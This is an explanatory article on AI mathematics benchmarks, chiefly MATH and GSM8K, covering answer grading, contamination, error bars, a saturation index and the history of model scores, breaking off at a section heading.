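# Mathematics benchmarks for AI: how MATH and its successors were built, saturated and misread

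## How a mathematics benchmark works and when it is saturated

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, because these require careful step-by-step reasoning and a computer can check most answers without human judgment, so a test costs little to run on many systems. The systems are nearly always language models, programs such as GPT-4 or Claude that learn from a very large body of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

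Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* traces these tests in order: computer-generated school exercises from Google DeepMind in 2019, word problems (GSM8K) and high-school competition problems (MATH) in 2021, then olympiad and research questions. Scores tended to start low and climb fast; on MATH they rose from about 5% at release to 94.8% in 2024. Once several systems score near the top of a test, it no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. People use the word loosely, for anything from "models can do this now" to "the differences on this leaderboard are noise". Those are different claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a score is produced.

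### From a problem to a percentage

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), includes a sample problem about counting the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. Either both marbles are yellow, which gives one pair, or they differ in colour, which gives $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ pairs, so the answer is 7.

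In a test, the model receives the problem statement through a harness, the software that provides its instructions and tools, sets its budget and collects its answer. The model's reply usually includes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the answer, either because the instructions ask for step-by-step work or because the developer trained the model to produce it (a reasoning model). The final answer should appear in an agreed place, which for MATH is inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A program extracts the contents of the box, standardizes their format and compares them with the reference answer, the 7 stored with the problem. When standardizing answers, Hendrycks and colleagues ignore spaces, accept an answer with or without its units, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and allow the factors of a polynomial in any order. If the two strings then match, the model gets 1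 for the problem, otherwise 0, and its accuracy is the average over the whole set.

This is final-answer grading, which checks only the boxed answer and ignores the reasoning. A model gets full credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning is nonsense, but no credit for a perfect solution if it does not box its answer.

Mistakes in collecting answers have distorted real rankings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, ran a widely used ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard was a wrapper around a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. In July 2024 a user called invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72% on the hardest MATH problems. The leaderboard later showed the same model at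 31%. When MaziyarPanahi asked about a mismatch in the records in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the staff replied that they had found a fault in how their program read MATH answers and had recomputed the scores from the same model outputs. That fault probably accounts for most of the jump. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the staff gave ChuckMcSneed a related explanation, that correct answers went uncounted because the model did not write a set phrase the harness required before the answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-marked all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a better answer checker.

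Benchmark authors often split their problems into a training set, which developers may use to teach a model, and a test set, which determines the score. MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The split only works if the test problems stay out of the training data. A model's training data is contaminated if it contains test problems or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, because models learn largely from the web, where popular test sets also circulate. Some authors therefore keep a held-out set that model developers never see.

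A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so testers may let it attempt each problem several times, and they can score those attempts in different ways. Suppose a model tries the marble problem eight times. Three attempts end in 7, four end in 15 (the number of pairs if the yellow marbles were distinguishable) and one ends in 6 (the yellow pair forgotten). The average mark is 3/8. A majority vote takes the most common answer, 15, and scores zero. Pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, gives full marks. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a set of runs on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.8% over eight attempts and reached 76.7% by pass@8. Both figures are valid, but pass@k reflects practical performance only if somebody can pick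 out the right answer, and a user who could already do that would have less need of the model.

An accurately computed score may still measure something other than what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to school word problems) and a metric (exact match with the reference answer). Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. In one of the paper's examples, validity is limited because a competition that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success there does not predict success with larger numbers.

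### The margin of error

Suppose a model solves a share $s$ of $n$ problems. Each mark is 0 or 1 and has variance $s(1-s)$. The average of $n$ independent marks has that variance divided by $n$, and the square root gives the standard error of the score:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random draw from a much larger stock of similar problems. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move with a new draw, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For a score of 65.5% on MATH's 5,000 test problems, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. For the same score, it would be 2.1 points on 500 problems and nearly 9 on a competition paper of thirty.

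The standard error of the gap between two models' scores can be estimated by squaring each model's standard error, adding the squares and taking the square root. A paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each problem, generally gives a smaller standard error.

Most benchmarks don't meet the assumption of a random draw, because authors use the problems they can get. When several problems are variants of one another, they carry less information than the same number of unrelated problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. More often, papers give no standard errors at all. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare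 results.

### Why 100% may be out of reach

The standard error describes chance. A wrong reference answer does a different kind of damage, which no amount of repetition averages out. Let a share $e$ of the $n$ reference answers be wrong. A flawless solver gives the correct answer to every problem, so its answer disagrees with the stored one on $en$ of them, and the program marks those as errors. Its score is

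$$\frac{n - en}{n} = 1 - e.$$

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 95%, which is the benchmark's ceiling. A model that scores 94% has failed roughly one in a hundred of the sound problems, although its score suggests six in a hundred. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) warned that faults in a dataset can make a perfect score impossible for even the best possible model, and added that nobody had worked out the real ceiling for the vast majority of benchmarks.

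Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, searched for faulty questions in fifteen older benchmarks that the field regarded as finished. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, they found a question about 14 bags of cookies that asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer is 2. Other questions contradicted themselves or lacked information. They estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty, and they regard such counts as lower bounds because the method misses a faulty question when every model's answer matches the stored one.

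On four of the fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rates reported for leading models. Those models therefore scored above the expected ceiling of $1-e$, where $e$ is the share of faulty questions. This can happen when a question is ambiguous and a model chooses the reading its author had in mind. It can also happen when a model reproduces a wrong stored answer, which is hard to do by reasoning but easy from memory. Once the merely ambiguous questions are set aside, a score above $1-e$ is therefore a reason to suspect contamination.

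### Saturation and stagnation

The simplest way to define saturation is by a fixed score. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models were saturated, and 60% of the other 25 dated from 2025. The rule is easy to apply and shows how quickly tests age, but it is a poor measure of whether a test can still distinguish between models. If the five best models score 81, 85, 89, 93 and 97% on several thousand problems, the test can still rank them reliably.

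*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a benchmark as saturated when both the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. The definition does not include human performance. Models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from each other, and human baselines are often missing or unreliable.

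Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation when a benchmark's top models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling. Stagnation can end, whereas a benchmark whose top models have reached the ceiling can't separate them again. All current models may share a weakness that the next training method removes, and their scores then spread out again. This happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, according to Akhtar and Reuel's conference slides (2026).

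### The saturation index, step by step

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the noise expected in that gap. They chose five models because most leaderboards list only five to seven recent and capable ones. For example, if the best model scores 96.4% on a test of 500 problems and the fifth best scores 95%, the gap is 1.4 percentage points.

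The calculation begins by shrinking the test. In place of $n$ it uses an effective size $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns 500 problems into about 22.4. The reason is practical: the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with raw sizes the largest ones would have almost no uncertainty at all. Next comes the standard error of the gap:

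$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0347 + 0.0475}{22.4}} \approx 0.061$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, a ratio of signal to noise:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta} = \frac{0.014}{0.061} \approx 0.23$$

The index is then

$$S = \exp(-R^2) \approx 0.95.$$

The index runs from 0 to 1, and it is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, from 0.01 to 0.3 low, from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high. The invented test above falls in the very high range, as does MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The top five MATH-500 scores in the study lie between 98.2 and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92. Other researchers have begun to use the scale; *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it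 to tests of code, mathematics, question answering and writing.

If the same scores are used with the raw size, $n = 500$, the standard error of the gap drops to 0.0128, $R$ rises to 1.09, and the index falls to 0.30, on the border between low and moderate. The difference comes entirely from the exponent applied to the size.

| Step | Effective size, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Raw size, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
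| Problems counted | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Normalised range $R$ | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Index $S$ | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The square root is a compromise between ignoring the size of a test and letting size determine the result, and no statistical theorem yields it. For 500 problems, it inflates the standard error almost fivefold. Messing's finding gives some support for a smaller increase. If ordinary standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and the index for this example would be between 0.65 and 0.83. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from another setting, but it suggests that 0.95 is too high and 0.30 too low.

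The cut-offs also need care. By the usual 95% criterion, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, two models are indistinguishable as long as $R$ stays below 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. In the example, the first and fifth models are indistinguishable under either calculation, although one index counts as "very high" and the other as barely "moderate". The index measures how small the gap is relative to the noise, and two models can still be indistinguishable when its value sounds low.

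The formula does not account for a benchmark's true ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues seldom know. They use the best observed score instead, so every benchmark is at its "ceiling" by construction. LiveBench, a general test that its makers refresh regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, although its best models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but they could not have concluded that from the index alone. Anyone who uses the index also has to look at the scores and, ideally, at the share of wrong reference answers.

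### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the reports that developers publish with their models. Twenty-nine had an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. They also recorded properties of each benchmark that might affect how quickly it saturates: its age, its size, whether the test answers are public, whether it is multiple choice, who wrote the questions, and which languages it covers.

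Most of the expected safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as much as tests with free answers. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but much of the difference is explained by their being 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of comparable age. In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of problems predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller tests more saturated.

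The finding about size follows partly from the formula for the index, which includes the number of problems. Given identical scores, a test a hundred times larger has a standard error about three times smaller, and so a lower index. Writing larger tests is still good advice, because more problems do separate models better. But the regression was almost certain to find a link between size and the index, so it is weak evidence about how models behave.

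Older benchmarks are more often saturated, but the evidence for an effect of age is thin. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, a trend that Akhtar and colleagues report is not statistically significant alone. The trend is clearer in their regression, but that has many predictors for sixty data points. They attribute it to developers tuning their models against the same fixed target year after year, though they concede that their data cannot establish the cause. The trend could also arise because older tests were designed for weaker models.

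The study found no difference between public and private benchmarks and concludes that secrecy does not prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a considerable protective effect. It is also not obvious that secrecy should help, since a held-out set guards against memorised answers, but models that have become better at mathematics will still saturate it.

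The labels are the least stable part of the study. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the effective size with the raw size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. When they ignored size, 23.3% did. Most moves were to a neighbouring bin, and the order of the benchmarks changed much less (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88). The study therefore supports comparisons such as "MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam", a broad set of expert-level questions with an index of 0.22. It gives weaker support to the headline figure of nearly half, because using raw sizes lowers every index and could only have reduced the count of 29.

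### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation means the models have mastered the task if the problems represent a well-defined ability, the reference answers are sound and the top models have converged near the real ceiling. A saturated test of three-digit addition could meet these conditions. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too coarse to show real differences between models, and a reader mistakes the bunching for mastery.

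Telling the two apart requires examining the last few per cent of the score, which people usually don't do. Deveci and Ataman observe that developers report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it. The assumption behind this habit is that the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption by correcting or removing the faulty questions in their fifteen sets, so that 100% became attainable. In most of the sets, more than half of the apparent model failures were due to faults in the data, but the rest were real. On most of the cleaned sets, including school word problems, none of the leading models of January 2025 answered every question correctly.

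## The MATH dataset and its rise from 7% to the ceiling

In 2021 the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tried on MATH solved 6.9% of the test problems. By January 2026 the leading models solved about 96% of a 500-problem sample. Better models account for most of that rise. But the published scores also differ in how many attempts a model had, which problems it was given and how a program read its answers, so comparing them directly is misleading.

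### Where the problems came from

Most earlier mathematics tests for language models used either formal theorem proving, in which a model writes proofs in a specialised computer language, or generated exercises, such as long divisions, that a solver can finish by following a known procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems in ordinary language for which the solver first has to find a method. MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, and heuristics here are the rules of thumb people try when no standard procedure applies.

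The problems come from American school competitions, including the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which any high-school student can enter, and the AIME, a harder exam for students who do well on those. The contests go back decades, and the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company with a large online community for competition mathematics, keeps many of the old papers on its website. That made the problems easy to collect, but many of them were on the public web, often with discussions of how to solve them, before anyone tested a model on them.

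Each of the 12,500 problems has a worked solution and a boxed final answer. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following AoPS. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. The levels are relative to the subject, so a level-5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level-3 problem in precalculus.

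Geometry problems often need a figure, and the models of 2021 could only read text. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore stored the figures as code in Asymptote, a language for technical drawing. A model has to work out the shape from coordinates and drawing commands.

### Marking two problems

A program can grade answers by comparing text only if the reference answers follow a fixed form. In MATH, probabilities are simplified fractions, polynomials run from the highest power to the lowest, and variables in an expression appear in alphabetical order. The program then only has to handle harmless differences in how models write the same answer.

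In one of the easier problems, four of the six seats in a train compartment are broken, Wilhelm ticks four seats at random on a form, and the solver must find the probability that he ticks the broken ones. There are $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ ways to choose four seats and only one is right, so the answer is $\frac{1}{15}$. A model gets the mark whether it writes the fraction with a slash or with either of two typesetting commands that differ only in print size. It gets no mark for 0.067, which is fair because that value is rounded and the problem requires a common fraction. An answer of $\frac{2}{30}$ equals $\frac{1}{15}$, but it would probably be marked wrong too, because none of the published rules reduces fractions.

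Hugging Face gives a level-5 example. An operation $\#$ satisfies $r \,\#\, 0 = r$ and $r \,\#\, s = s \,\#\, r$, and also $(r+1) \,\#\, s = (r \,\#\, s) + s + 1$. What is $11 \,\#\, 5$? The first two rules give $0 \,\#\, 5 = 5$. By the third, each increase of $r$ by one adds $5 + 1 = 6$. Eleven increases lead from $0 \,\#\, 5$ to $11 \,\#\, 5$, so

$$11 \,\#\, 5 = 5 + 11 \cdot 6 = 71.$$

Suppose a model reasons this way and ends its reply with a boxed 71. The original program would find the box and award the mark. Hugging Face's old leaderboard program would have given zero because it looked for a set closing sentence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, would also give zero because it tells models to put the answer on a last line that starts with "ANSWER:". When the answer is in that format, Epoch AI compares it with the correct one in three ways: as text, with a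 computer algebra library that recognises 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and with a model judge. It normally plots the judge's verdict.

Both organisations use only the 1,324 level-5 problems of the test set, known as MATH Level 5 or MATH-Hard. When Hugging Face re-marked its leaderboard on these problems, scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average, or about 61 more answers marked correct per model. The old marking program had failed to extract the answer from a reply that boxed 41, and it had parsed the equation of a plane as 0. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled.

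### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They trained the GPT-2 models first on their own collection of more than 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and about 5 million computer-generated ones, and then on the MATH training problems. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got the highest score, 6.9%. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was given only eight solved examples in its prompt, and it scored 5.2%. A smaller GPT-3 tested the same way got the lowest score, 3.0%.

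Increasing model size helped very little. A GPT-2 with a fifteenth of the largest version's parameters still scored 5.4%, and Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 40% would take $10^{35}$ parameters. They concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms.

Hendrycks and colleagues also asked the model to write out a full solution before its answer, a method that later became standard. This lowered the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of that gap is about half a point, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. They suggest that an early mistake derails everything the model writes after it, and they expected written steps to help once models made fewer such mistakes.

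Training on the worked solutions rather than the final answers alone raised accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9%. This is weaker evidence because the 0.6-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error.

Some of the few correct answers came with unsound reasoning. One problem is to find the smallest value of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ when $a > b > 0$ and $ab = 8$. GPT-2 wrote a string of false inequalities that ended in a boxed 8, the correct answer.

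### Six students and twenty problems

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 of them. One of the two students who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made only arithmetic mistakes. All six studied computer science. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of the authors.

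Twenty problems give a very rough measurement. For 18 out of 20, the standard error formula gives 6.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. A better method is to ask which true success rates $p$ are compatible with a score of 0.9, using the standard error that each $p$ would itself produce:

$$|0.9 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}$$

The human test of MATH used only 20 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 18 runs from about 70% to 97%. For the student with 8 correct answers, it runs from about 22% to 61%. The scores of 13, 14 and 15 are almost no evidence of which of those three students was better.

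Hendrycks and colleagues offered the survey only as a rough guide, but others have overinterpreted it. Skuse writes that an average computer science PhD student scores about 40%, but that figure comes from one student, whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe as not especially liking mathematics. The medallist's 90% is not the limit of human ability either, because the test allowed only three minutes per problem. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% given enough time.

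### Minerva: mathematical text and voting

The first large jump came a year later from Google. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from scientific preprints and web pages with formulas. Their cleaning program removed the web pages' formatting but kept the formulas. Minerva's prompt contained four problems with full solutions, so it wrote out its own steps before answering.

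| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, training on mathematical text added 24.8 points, and a majority vote over 64 attempts added another 16.7. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which has more than sixty times as many parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would achieve little, but most of the improvement here came from better training data. It is unclear how much the written steps contributed, because every run in the comparison used them.

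Lewkowycz and colleagues attribute the effect of voting to problems having many possible wrong answers and usually very few right ones. Wrong attempts are spread across different answers, so the right answer can win the vote even if only a minority of attempts reach it. Pass@k gives much higher scores, such as 84.5% for the 62-billion-parameter model with 256 attempts.

They also checked by hand how often a correct answer came from faulty reasoning. From a sample of 20 problems at each level, they estimated a rate of 8% overall and 30% at level 5. The level-5 figure rests on at most 20 solutions and could easily be off by 15 points. The estimate was also 30% for problems that voting got wrong and only one of the 256 attempts answered correctly. After correcting for this, they put the pass@256 score at more than 68%.

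Minerva could have memorised some of the problems, since old contest problems circulate online. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly and on which its sampled answers agreed most. They searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar passages and found none of the 100 problems among the 250 closest matches. Making small changes to twenty problems also made no clear difference to accuracy, though twenty is a small sample. Together, these checks make it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the gain.

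### GPT-4 and a model that checks each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tried to improve on voting. They started with GPT-4 before it had any training on human preferences and trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained it on its own correct solutions to MATH training problems, mainly to teach it to write one step per line. This is a legitimate use of the training problems, but the resulting score comes from a system that had practised this type of problem.

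The new element was a second model, which judged the solutions. There are two ways to train such a judge. In outcome supervision, it learns from whether the final answer was right. In process supervision, people mark every step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the judge learns to predict those marks. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step marks on 75,000 solutions. To score a new solution, the judge estimates for each step $i$ the probability $p_i$ that the step is correct, and multiplies:

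$$\text{score} = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_k$$

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The system generates up to 1,860 solutions per problem and submits the one with the highest score.

With the judge from process supervision choosing among its solutions, the model solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. This clearly beat both a majority vote and the judge from outcome supervision, which did only slightly better than the vote. The 28-point gain over Minerva's majority vote on MATH reflects a stronger base model as well as better selection, and the two results come from different sets of problems. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of selection by using the same base model throughout. On 84 problems from recent AMC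 papers, with 100 attempts each, the majority vote solved 32.8% and process supervision 53.2%, so the 20-point difference comes from choosing better among the model's solutions.

The AMC papers appeared after OpenAI had compiled the data for GPT-4's original training, so the model can't have seen them there. Lightman and colleagues concede that some MATH test problems probably were in that data, although they saw no clear sign of memorisation. They also note that the judge often picked out correct solutions to problems on which only a few per cent of attempts succeeded, which would be odd if the model had memorised the answers. The AMC run used far fewer attempts per problem and probably had a different mix of difficulty, so the gap between 78.2% and 53.2% may not be due to contamination.

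### The 500 problems left over

MATH-500, the subset that most later papers report, came out of this experiment. Lightman and colleagues needed step marks on many different problems and worried that the judge would overfit to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept a random 500 for testing. These 500 have a mix of subjects and levels similar to the full test set's.

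They then published the step marks as a free dataset, PRM800K. It includes problems from nine tenths of the original test set, so a model trained on it can get a score on all 5,000 that means little. The 500-problem test avoids this overlap and costs a tenth as much to run, but it is less precise. At a score of 78.2%, the 95% interval extends 3.6 points to either side. The 500 problems are also public, and some later models had them in their training data.

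### Reasoning models

The next step was OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, which Skuse reports scored 94.8% on MATH. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, lists o1 at 90.4% on its *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses its own sample of 500 problems. That is 22 fewer correct answers per 500, more than chance would usually produce, so the two tests probably differed in settings, marking or both.

Scores from a single evaluator are easier to compare. Vals AI measured 75.2% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024 that doesn't use long chains of thought, which put o1 15 points ahead. But o1 may have had advantages other than long reasoning. The best evidence comes from models that Vals AI tested both with and without extended reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% without it and 91.6% with it, and Nvidia's modified version of Meta's Llama 3.3 rose from 71.2% to 91.4%. Long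 reasoning alone added about 15 to 20 points for these two models. In 2021, writing out steps had made GPT-2 less accurate. The reversal fits the snowball explanation, since a long derivation helps only if the model rarely makes mistakes or can notice them.

The gain was much smaller for some other models. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 93.0% to 95.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 91.6% to 91.8%. Both models already scored above 90%, so they had little room to improve. They may also write out careful solutions with the setting off.

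| System | Score | Test problems | Attempts per problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 5,000 | 1 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 5,000 | 1 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 50.3% | 5,000 | 64, majority vote | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GPT-4 with process supervision | 78.2% | 500 | up to 1,860, judge selects | Lightman and colleagues |
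| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.2% | 500 | 1 | Vals AI |
| o1 | 90.4% | 500 | 1 | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | 500 | 1 | Vals AI |

By the summer of 2024, an ordinary model did about as well in one attempt as the 2023 system had with up to 1,860 attempts and a trained judge. Plotting all seven figures on one line therefore makes progress after 2023 look slower than it was.

Scores on the hardest problems soon rose too. Epoch AI said it used MATH Level 5 because current models had not yet saturated it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 279 level-5 problems from both halves of the dataset. GPT-4-turbo solved 57.0%, GPT-4o 67.0% and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, 94.3%. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short program that tries every case can solve many of these problems, so they don't test whether a model with a code interpreter can find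 an elegant method.

### The last four per cent

Vals AI has retired the test because scores are saturated. Its final table, from January 2026, has Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%, so each is one problem ahead of the next. The model in sixteenth place scored 93.8%. Its gap from the top is less than 1.96 standard errors, so by this criterion the table can't separate the first sixteen models. A paired comparison might separate a few.

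MATH is still useful for other purposes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses it to study whether smaller models' mistakes can be detected, since those models still get many of its problems wrong. The study's marking program, too, fails to recognise some answers that are mathematically equivalent to the stored one.

Gemini 3 Pro missed 18 of the 500 problems, and wrong reference answers could account for some of those. *ASyMOB* (2025), which introduces a symbolic algebra test, puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematics benchmarks at up to 5 to 10%. In its example from another competition set, a stray comma separates the two factors of the correct answer, $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, so correct replies no longer match it. But that range doesn't come from an audit of MATH, and it looks too high for the 500-problem version. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect solver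 would score 95%, and several models have scored higher. The best model in the study by Akhtar and colleagues scored 99.2%, missing only four problems. Unless that model had memorised wrong reference answers, which is possible with a public test, very few of the 500 reference answers can be faulty.

Missing diagrams are another possible cause. Hendrycks and colleagues printed their twenty human-test problems without the diagram that the train-seat problem refers to. The omission makes no difference there, because the text gives all the numbers. It would matter in another MATH problem, where Dora walks at random along the lines of a grid and the solver has to find the probability that she circles a grey square in her first four steps. Without the drawing code, the solver can't tell which paths are open to her. A marking program would count a wrong answer to such a problem like any other failure.

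Some of the misses are real mistakes. Vals AI prints one of them in full, for the problem

$$\frac{1}{\cos^2 10^\circ} + \frac{1}{\sin^2 20^\circ} + \frac{1}{\sin^2 40^\circ}.$$

The model correctly rewrote the sum as 3 plus three squared cotangents, whose values it gave as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, so the answer is 12, but the model wrote that they add up to about 8 and gave 11 as its final answer. Like the olympiad medallist, it went wrong only in the arithmetic.

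A score of 96% therefore shows that a model can find the short final answer to nearly any problem of the kind American school contests set before 2021. It is weaker evidence about the hardest of those problems, because level 5 makes up only about 26% of the test set. A model that made all its mistakes there could score 96.4% overall with only about 86% at level 5. The score also doesn't measure the ability to write proofs, which MATH doesn't require, or how well a method carries over to unfamiliar problems. When Huang and colleagues changed their 279 problems just enough that the original method no longer worked, o1-mini's score fell from 94.3% to 78.5%, although part of that drop must be because the new problems were harder.

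## GSM8K and the tests that rewrite its problems

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, the same year as MATH. It is much easier than MATH, and leading models passed 95% on it within three years. Because the problems are simple, popular and public, researchers have used them more than any others to test whether models still score well when the problems change. Some researchers wrote new problems in the same style, some altered the old ones, and others corrected errors in the answer key. Several small models from 2023 and 2024 scored clearly lower on new problems than on the originals, while the scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped.

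### Problems written to order

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, considered MATH too hard to measure the progress of models at the time. They wanted problems that take two to eight steps but need nothing beyond early algebra. In one of them, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of balls. The first three groups add up to 48, so the answer is $62 - 48 = 14$.

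Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems in GSM8K, and workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote most of the rest. GPT-3 generated draft questions that the writers could use, change or ignore. Cobbe and colleagues told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, and measured the similarity between problems to catch reuse. If the writers had reused templates, a model could have learned a few of them from the training problems and applied them to the test problems.

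Other workers then solved every problem again, and Cobbe and colleagues fixed or dropped those where the answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller sample, solvers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that this share had serious errors or ambiguities, but said subtle errors might be more common.

### A verifier and a comparison with children

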